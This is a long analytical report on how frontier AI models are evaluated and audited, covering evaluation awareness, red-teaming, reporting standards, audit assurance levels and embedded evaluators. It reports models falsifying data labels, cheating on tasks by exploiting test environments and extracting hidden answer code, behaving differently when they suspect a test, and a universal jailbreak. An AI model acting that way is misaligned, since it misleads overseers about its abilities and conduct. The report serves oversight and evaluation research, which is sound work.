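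Apollo found that Astra often wrote that it might be in a test. At one of its high reasoning settings, Astra did so in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At its highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6%.

In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When Apollo's prompts explained the harm that false labels would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs, which gives an upper bound of 0.015% by the 3/*n* rule. Yet Apollo concluded that, given Astra's evaluation awareness and the short testing period, these low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. Another 20,000 runs would not have helped, because more runs reduce only the uncertainty that comes from chance.

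OpenAI tried to make its test harder for models to recognise by replaying real work. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the next step. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. After OpenAI removed every task in which either model had shown signs of this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol in the main category of serious misbehaviour.

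That is decent evidence, but the filter catches only the suspicions that a model writes down. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without saying so, according to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He agreed with the company that this was not distorting the results much, but added "Yet." OpenAI found that Astra had much more control over its chain of thought than earlier models. For chains of similar length, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. As that control grows, the written reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to what the model has noticed.

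Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's supply-chain test, Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and it sometimes spotted real mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that the targets were fake, the 60 runs are weaker evidence that it would attack real ones. AISI could not tell how much this mattered and was running further experiments. It also noted that, in real incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking unauthorised actions.

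AISI has begun to study whether models can distinguish an evaluation from real deployment. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for sabotage of safety research and also examined how well the models could make this distinction. Every report that a model behaved well needs to include how well that model could tell it was being evaluated.

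### A trial of AI help in a biology laboratory

Companies often test for biological risk by asking a model difficult questions about viruses. But the concern is whether a person with the model could do something in a laboratory that they couldn't do without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the largest randomised trial of its kind.

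The study recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. Of these, 77, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, each person worked alone on five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

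The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, so a company could truthfully write in a system card that the trial found no significant benefit from AI.

But this result was very uncertain. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut novices' success by three quarters or made them more than two and a half times as likely to succeed. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

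Other results favoured the AI group, which did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached the intermediate step in 21 of the 22 cases that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the one they had registered in advance.

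Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. This fairly describes what happened to these 153 people, but the main result does not support so strong a claim about what the models can do for novices in general.

The trial is also evidence against treating benchmark scores as a measure of danger. Models that outperform experts on written biology tests did not turn beginners into competent virologists. The models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

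The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so the trial could not show whether someone could complete a whole project alone. They also warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. The models date from mid-2025, and the subjects were novices. Two funders each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. One of the two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies. The researchers state that the funders had no authority over the design.

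A result about novices also cannot show what a skilled group could do. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and the Boston trial is not evidence for or against that claim.

### One model and three measurements

In June 2026, the nonprofit METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol whose results varied widely depending on one scoring decision. METR gives a model software tasks and records how long each takes a skilled person. It then estimates the model's "50% time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

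OpenAI gave METR unusually good access, including the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, but Sol's behaviour complicated the evaluation. On some tasks, it exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden shortcuts instead of solving the problem. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected this kind of cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

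| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond the range that the tasks measure reliably |

The first figure is about a day and a half of a person's work, and the last is nearly seven working weeks. There is a case for each method. Someone who wants to use the model for honest work should count cheating as failure. In an assessment of danger, that could understate what the model can do, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it properly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it never did, although finding the exploit also takes skill. Discarding the runs avoids both errors but left METR with no data for several of the longest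 tasks, so the interval extends past five working years.

METR published all of these numbers and did not describe any of them as robust, but a developer could have put any one of them in a system card without saying anything false.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. That judgement relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) concluded that Sol did not reach even the lower High level. METR's stated conclusion concerned the Critical level, so it does not confirm OpenAI's stronger claim. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI a right to review the post.

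METR found Sol's cheating somewhat reassuring because it was so open that OpenAI caught and reported it, which suggests that the company would notice something worse. METR added that it could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to hide it.

A well-behaved model and a model that conceals its misbehaviour can produce the same results in behavioural tests, so a sceptic could fairly object that such tests make both good and bad behaviour a cause for concern. METR argues that ordinary pre-release tests cannot distinguish the two models, and that doing so requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

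### Standards for reporting a test

Reporting standards try to give readers the details that would let them notice such problems. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its first version applies to chemical and biological benchmarks and has 28 criteria in six groups:

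- the threat that the test is relevant to, with an example question;
- how the developer built and scored the test;
- which version of the model it tested, with what safeguards, and how it tried to draw out the ability;
- the results, with the number of runs and the uncertainty;
- how people, or another suitable comparison, performed;
- what the developer concluded, and what result would have proved it wrong.

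If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead. This addresses much of the argument for secrecy, because the public learns that someone outside the company has seen the evidence.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly for their detail, but even the fullest account of a single test met or partly met only 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. Seven criteria were not met, even partly, by any report. None of the reports included an example question, gave full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or stated concretely what would have overturned its conclusions. The companies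 wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so the results serve as a baseline and don't show that the companies broke a promise to follow the standard.

Its examples show how an omission can change a reader's conclusion. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, using a format with one correct answer per question. On a harder format, which the test's makers recommended after OpenAI's report came out, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

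Like the Foundation Model Transparency Index, STREAM assesses only the reporting, not the underlying work, as McCaslin and colleagues make clear. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a newer scheme that gathers published results into a common format, has the same limitation. Its completeness scores measure what a developer has documented, not whether a result is good enough for a model to be safe.

The first version of STREAM also leaves out red-teaming, where reporting is weaker still. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the hardest to check. Researchers can rerun an ordinary benchmark, but when a company reports that its red team found no increase in biological risk above its threshold, it almost never publishes the protocol or the reason for choosing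 that threshold.

They propose that authors who cannot release their evidence should show it to a confidential panel. Authors who cannot do even that could still describe their work, but could not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold. This rule is sensible, and companies could adopt it immediately. As a NeurIPS rule, it would have limited effect because it would apply only to conference submissions, and companies publish system cards on their own websites.

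The rule would matter most in close cases. Anthropic judged in June that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In the same summary, Anthropic said METR's outside testing was "consistent with" its conclusion that the model remained well below the company's human engineers at automated AI research. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much uncertainty a phrase like "consistent with" can conceal.

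### Reassurance and real faults

Critics have long suspected that red-teaming exists partly to reassure people. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) observes that it eases the fears of the public, governments and investors. Feffer and colleagues went further, arguing that offering red-teaming as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater". They were writing when a US executive order, since rescinded, had made red-teaming central to federal AI policy. Of the six exercises they studied, companies had published examples of harmful behaviour from only three, and a full set of attacks from only one.

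Those exercises are now old, and disclosure has improved in some ways. The Astra card gives the number of runs, the testing time for one outside group and that group's doubts about its results. But OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and expanded on the limits of its alignment tests only six days later, when it revised the card. The revision includes the warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

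The best reply to the critics is that red teams keep finding real faults, as AISI did in its supply-chain test and in its work on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI needed only six hours of expert effort to find a universal jailbreak, a way to get round the model's safeguards for many kinds of request. The published finding was hardly reassuring, and it gave OpenAI a fault to fix before the public could use the model. Feffer and colleagues themselves accept that red-teaming may work well inside companies.

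The critics are right that companies can present a clean result as proof of safety when it may only reflect a short search. But the search itself is not just for show, and GPT-5.5 illustrates both points. AISI, a government body, produced evidence that the model's safeguards had failed. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the jailbreak and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks they had verified. AISI could not properly test that version before OpenAI released it, so the public had only the company's word that the safeguards now worked.

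## How an audit verifies a developer's safety claims

The public had to rely on OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5's safeguards had been repaired. An auditor's job is to check such claims against the company's internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the auditor two tasks. The first is to verify what the company claims, for example that it tested the same version of a model that it released. The second is to judge the company's systems and practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. A true claim can still describe an inadequate practice. For example, an auditor could confirm a developer's report that outside testers had three days with a model and still find that too short.

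A compliance review is narrower, because the reviewer checks only whether a company has followed its own safety framework. It is easier to carry out, since the company has already written the standard, but like SB 53 it favours companies that make vague promises.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security failures, and harms from how people use AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act covers the last kind, so an auditor who checked only for compliance with those laws would not examine it.

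### The stages of an audit

An audit starts with a contract that sets its scope. The final report should list whatever the auditor left out and why, including anything the company refused to show. The auditor also needs to be free to widen the scope, because some problems appear only once the work has begun.

The next step is to set criteria for what evidence would be good enough. The paper recommends pre-registration, a practice from science in which the auditor writes down the questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, an auditor who decided how to count cheating only after seeing the scores could have chosen between a result of 11 hours and one of 270 hours.

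The access an auditor needs depends on how much confidence the audit is meant to give. At a minimum, the auditor can query the model through an API, the interface that outside software uses. Deeper access includes internal risk assessments, meeting notes, incident reports, interviews with staff and versions of the model without safeguards. Companies already share secrets with outsiders in other settings. In mergers, for instance, a "clean team" reads the other firm's confidential files but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An AI developer could likewise protect its secrets by lending auditors monitored laptops or having them work on its premises.

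The auditor also needs to keep its test questions secret. If the company can watch the tests or keep the questions, it may train its next model on them, which would make the test worthless. Auditors can plant distinctive data in their questions to detect later whether a model was trained on them. The paper says that if a company withholds a record without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

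Once auditors have access, they can gather evidence by rerunning a sample of the company's own tests, trying to bypass the safeguards, or comparing the written release procedure with what staff say happened.

The company then sees the draft findings and can correct factual errors or supply evidence that the auditor missed. It may also repair faults before the report comes out. Those repairs are good for safety, but someone who reads only the final version may never learn what the auditor first found. METR handled this well by publishing two successive reviews together. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a 3 March draft of the risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and appeared alongside its earlier review of the 11 February version, with an appendix on how the two reviews differ.

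The finished report gives the auditor's conclusions, reasoning, reservations, recommendations and level of confidence. Under the paper's plan, the company's board and executives get the full text, as do regulators in some cases. The public gets a summary or a redacted version, and the auditor attests that any summary is fair. So only the company's own directors and, where the law provides for it, a regulator can question the company about the details.

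### Why the unit is the company

An auditor can assess a model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusions about the company that made it. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an abstraction error, and models in internal use are the clearest example. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the models the company had on 15 July. Only Anthropic could use the most capable one, which it called Model 2 and rated slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. An auditor who examined only the released models could have described them accurately without learning that Model 2 existed.

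Tests of a released model can also give misleading results. A company can change the filters, tools or instructions around a model without changing the model, so customers no longer use the product the auditor tested. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm as part of an agent that takes many steps. A company may protect its public product well but keep the model on poorly guarded research servers, from which a thief could take it and run it without safeguards.

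The paper therefore recommends that lead auditors examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. If a company cannot account for a large share of its computing power, it may have trained a model it hasn't disclosed, or it may not know what its own staff are doing. Governance covers who makes which decisions and under what pressure. An auditor who knows who wrote a safety document, and what that person stood to gain from it, can better judge how far to trust it.

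All this is a lot to inspect, but the paper allows a single audit to cover only part of a company, as long as the auditor states how that part relates to the rest.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how thorough an audit was. Without them, an auditor who spent three weeks on documents that the company chose and one who spent three years with access to everything could both report that they found no serious problem.

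| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | Glaring faults; dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training and test logs; unredacted safety documents; decision records; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | Negligence; cherry-picked results; practice that departs from policy |
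| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full; training data; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including major secret training runs |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus physical inspections and tamper-evident records from the hardware | That nobody has an entirely new way to evade the checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs |

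The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. It concedes that some other professions would not call an AAL-1 engagement an audit.

The paper's cost estimates, which it describes as very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. For a company just over SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, a $600,000 AAL-1 audit would cost about 0.12% of annual revenue. Cost is therefore unlikely to stop a large developer from commissioning an audit.

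The technical obstacles are bigger. In January 2026, the paper judged AAL-3 very difficult at the least and AAL-4 infeasible. At those levels, auditors have to know that nothing important is missing from what they see, which is much harder than checking what is there. For example, an employee could switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry a model out of the building on a USB stick. It is also hard to track computing power well enough to reveal a hidden training run. Giving auditors more access also increases what a leak could expose. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried out secure hardware that lets an outsider run tests without either side revealing its secrets, but only on small systems that were not in production. The paper's guess was that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon.

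### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims to protect its model weights against theft. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. The claim is too vague to audit, because defenses that stop an outside criminal may not stop an employee or a foreign intelligence service. So the auditor first asks which attackers the developer means, and the developer answers that it can stop outside criminals and any employee acting alone.

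At AAL-1, the auditor reads the security policy, interviews a few key staff and collects signed statements. If the policy requires two people to approve any copying of the weights, the auditor can report that the rule exists and that the documents are consistent with it, but not whether anyone obeys it.

At AAL-2, the auditor compares a sample of access logs with the approvals, reads the reports of past incidents and brings in specialists to try to break in. This could show that staff ignore the rule when they are in a hurry. But a sample can miss serious problems. Suppose 200 accounts can reach the weights, and three of them belong to people who should have lost access. A thief would need only one of those three. If the auditor checks 20 accounts at random, the chance of missing all three is (180 × 179 × 178) / (200 × 199 × 198), or about 73%.

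At AAL-3, the audit covers every system that holds the weights rather than a sample, and the auditors follow a continuous record of who opens or copies the weights. An unapproved copy would probably show up within hours. If someone had tampered with the monitoring system, though, the auditors would see no sign of the copy.

At AAL-4, the finding should hold even if the company were trying to deceive the auditors. Several teams work independently, any attempt to alter the logs is detectable, and specialists take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering. Inspectors arrive at data centres at short notice, and employees can earn a reward for reporting a theft.

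The company could truthfully advertise its security as "independently audited" in all of these cases, so a customer who doesn't know the level can't tell whether anyone checked any logs.

### When a finding expires

An auditor's finding applies only to what the auditor examined. If the company replaces its safety filter the following week, the finding is still accurate for the old filter but doesn't cover the new one.

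*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, its safety settings and how customers access it. The certificate would also define which changes are big enough to require a new review. Such a change would suspend or downgrade the certificate until the auditor had reviewed the change. The paper suggests reviewing governance once or twice a year, reviewing training runs and releases as they happen, and monitoring the behaviour of deployed systems continuously and automatically.

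It is hard to decide how much an AI product can change before its certificate stops being valid. Financial auditors have thresholds for what counts as a big change, but nobody has agreed on one for AI. If the threshold is too low, a company that updates its product every week will never hold a valid certificate, but if it is too high, the certificate will describe an outdated version of the product.

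Anthropic's risk reports already contain rough versions of such conditions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also apply to future models within a specified scope. The August 2026 report covers risks as of 15 July. METR published its reviews of two sections 97 and 113 days after that date, by which time Anthropic had released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The reviews are good evidence of how well Anthropic had judged its risks in July, but much weaker evidence about the models people were using in November.

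The version of a model tested before release can differ from the one released. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR had an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. This mismatch is fairly harmless for a test of dangerous abilities, since the public got the weaker model, but it could matter more for a test of safeguards.

### What METR found at Anthropic

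METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing this kind of audit has to a track record. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts METR's 2025 review among the first AAL-1 audits, though METR staff contributed to that paper. In most of these reviews, METR examined Anthropic's argument rather than building its own. In 2025, it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that its models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage.

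METR was less satisfied with part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which it reviewed in May. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. METR had access to non-public evidence, and its published *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR did not say that the risk was high. But a company that publishes an inadequate argument has not yet justified its conduct, even if the argument's conclusion is true.

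The sharpest disagreement came in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated AI research in the Risk Report.

METR published this review together with a much larger study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR had about eleven weeks with internal data and also interviewed employees. The study is closer to AAL-2 in length and access, although it measured the pace of research and did not audit safeguards. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between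 March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Days later, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz objected that, after METR's estimate, Anthropic could not be confident of that. His objection has some force, but METR's estimate concerned a different internal model, which Mowshowitz considers close to Mythos 5.2 in ability. The estimated range also starts at 1.3, which leaves room for doubt. Nobody had the job of settling the matter. Anthropic wrote the threshold, revised it and decided whether its own model had crossed it, while METR could only publish its disagreement.

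Readers could not check METR's side of the argument either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, and printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The risk of speeding up other companies is a serious concern for anyone who worries about the pace of AI, but it doesn't justify keeping the evidence from a regulator.

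Anthropic had even more control over an earlier review of the same risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made small changes after the company's comments but didn't change its conclusions. The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight" and say that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They also expected different terms in future. Even an unused veto matters, because readers see only the reviews that a company allows and can't tell from them whether it has blocked others.

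Other developers have had less of this scrutiny. METR's list of its work up to November 2026 includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and none of any other developer's. The closest equivalent is its 2025 review of OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss for dangerous abilities, which describes METR's recommendations and what OpenAI did about them.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was broader, covering the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the four had the right to approve the publication. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but warned that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". As long as participation is voluntary, the companies that open their records will attract most of the published criticism, and a developer that refuses every review will have no adverse findings.

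### Auditing without a settled standard

The dispute over Anthropic's threshold supports the common objection that AI audits have no settled criteria to audit against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model that scores well on alignment tests may only have learned to do well on the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes much of this, saying that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist and that current laws contain few substantive standards.

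The AI Evaluator Forum, which recommends terms for contracts between developers and outside evaluators, has produced a standard for how evaluators should work, called AEF-1. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes it as the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. Evaluators have to disclose who they are, what they examined, the limits on their access, any restrictions on what they may publish, and any conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. Their pay should not depend on the result, and they should be free to choose their own methods. Readers can learn from these disclosures that a company had a veto, but AEF-1 does not define how much risk is too much.

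The missing pass mark matters more for some claims than for others. An auditor can use records and interviews to find out whether staff followed the release procedure and whether the company sold the same model it tested. Security specialists have decades of experience testing whether a company can keep thieves out. Auditors can make these checks before there is a science of AI risk, and a company that fails them has told the public something false.

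Cotra's objection is strongest for claims that the risk of losing control of AI is low. For these claims, auditors can ask whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion, as METR did in May. This is useful, but it depends on the auditor's judgement, and two competent auditors could disagree. Writing a detailed standard too early would create another problem, because companies would work towards the standard instead of safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests fixing the goals and letting the methods change. This is sensible, though loose methods also make it easier for a company to find a lenient auditor.

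Researchers will probably have to develop better standards from the audits themselves, by comparing what different auditors examined and what they missed. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. This is a strong reason to publish more of the evidence. It also makes Anthropic's redactions more harmful than they look, since they also keep other researchers from learning how to improve the next audit.

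Companies can help by making claims specific enough to be proven false. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let outside groups, including Apollo Research, carry out assessments inside the company. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims Apollo will examine. One is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion (covertly working against the company's intentions) during internal use. Another is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Apollo will have to establish the claim about detection before a lack of recorded attempts can be strong evidence that none occurred.

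## Evaluators working inside the companies

Apollo's team will look for that evidence as embedded evaluators. An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside organisation but works within a developer, with access to its internal systems or staff. Most outside testers have instead received a nearly finished model shortly before its release, tested it and reported what it did.

### What visiting testers miss

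Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo also warns that a model with aims its developers did not intend could do serious damage while only the company is using it. For instance, it might start running somewhere without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. An outside evaluator who tested the successor just before release would be too late to prevent this damage.

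Many risks also depend on the company's procedures. If a visiting tester finds that a model sometimes hides its mistakes, the danger depends partly on whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use the model, and on what staff do when a monitor flags something. An embedded evaluator can ask the people who handle the alerts and compare their answers with the records. Those records come from real work, so they are useful when a model behaves better in tests because it recognises them.

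In its May review of Anthropic's argument about automated research, METR found that a survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. A reviewer can find such faults by reading the company's documents, but needs access to the staff to gather better evidence. METR had that access for its November study of AI's effect on Anthropic's research, so it could make its own estimate.

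A few days on site are not enough either. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they first had two days on site, and six in total after two more invitations. They had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Their visits came to at most 18 person-days, while Apollo's planned team of six, working full-time for four months, would have about 500.

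### The bank-examiner comparison

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, though it admits that the parallel isn't perfect. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, so regulators station examiners in its offices to spot dangerous risk-taking before it harms the public. Anthropic wants to narrow the same gap in knowledge without publishing everything.

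The comparison with bank examiners explains why an evaluator should work inside the company, but bank examiners have more power than METR. An examiner works for a regulator, and the bank can't choose a friendlier one or send the examiner home. Anthropic chose METR and let it in voluntarily. METR can't order Anthropic to change anything, so its influence depends mostly on what it can publish.

### From the September pledges to the agreements

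On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow AI development and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea. He promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). But CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) pointed out that nobody had settled who would fund the evaluators, what they could see or how they would report.

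The right to publish proved difficult to negotiate. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A source told Reuters that Anthropic later became more open in the talks. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access.

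Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire analyses AI models' inner workings.

The table compares three of the agreements. The terms for METR come mainly from Reuters and from Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's announcement. Those for Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its posts about the pilot, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Those for Transluce come from its own *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

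| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people | Size not announced; OpenAI must approve each member |
| Duration | Not reported | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Systems | Internal tools roughly on a par with those of Anthropic's risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Relevant code, data, training results and intermediate versions of models, within an agreed scope | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
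| Staff | May share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Only those OpenAI approves; Apollo may suggest others | Only those OpenAI approves |
| Payment | Anthropic planned for nonprofits to use their own funds | Not reported | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
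| Right to publish | No company veto | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say | A report under Transluce's editorial control, with no results on internal-only models |
| Disputes | METR may challenge redactions in public | Apollo may explain in public how the limits affect its conclusions | OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and a board committee |

METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and sample intermediate versions of the model, training records and monitoring records. As Mother Jones noticed, OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this arrangement was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR's ideal was for evaluators to have about the same access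 to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. It will publish some findings, but the main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement seemed "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". The work may well make the models safer, but work done mainly for the company does little for public accountability.

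### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's agreement with METR is the top tier of a system for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review.

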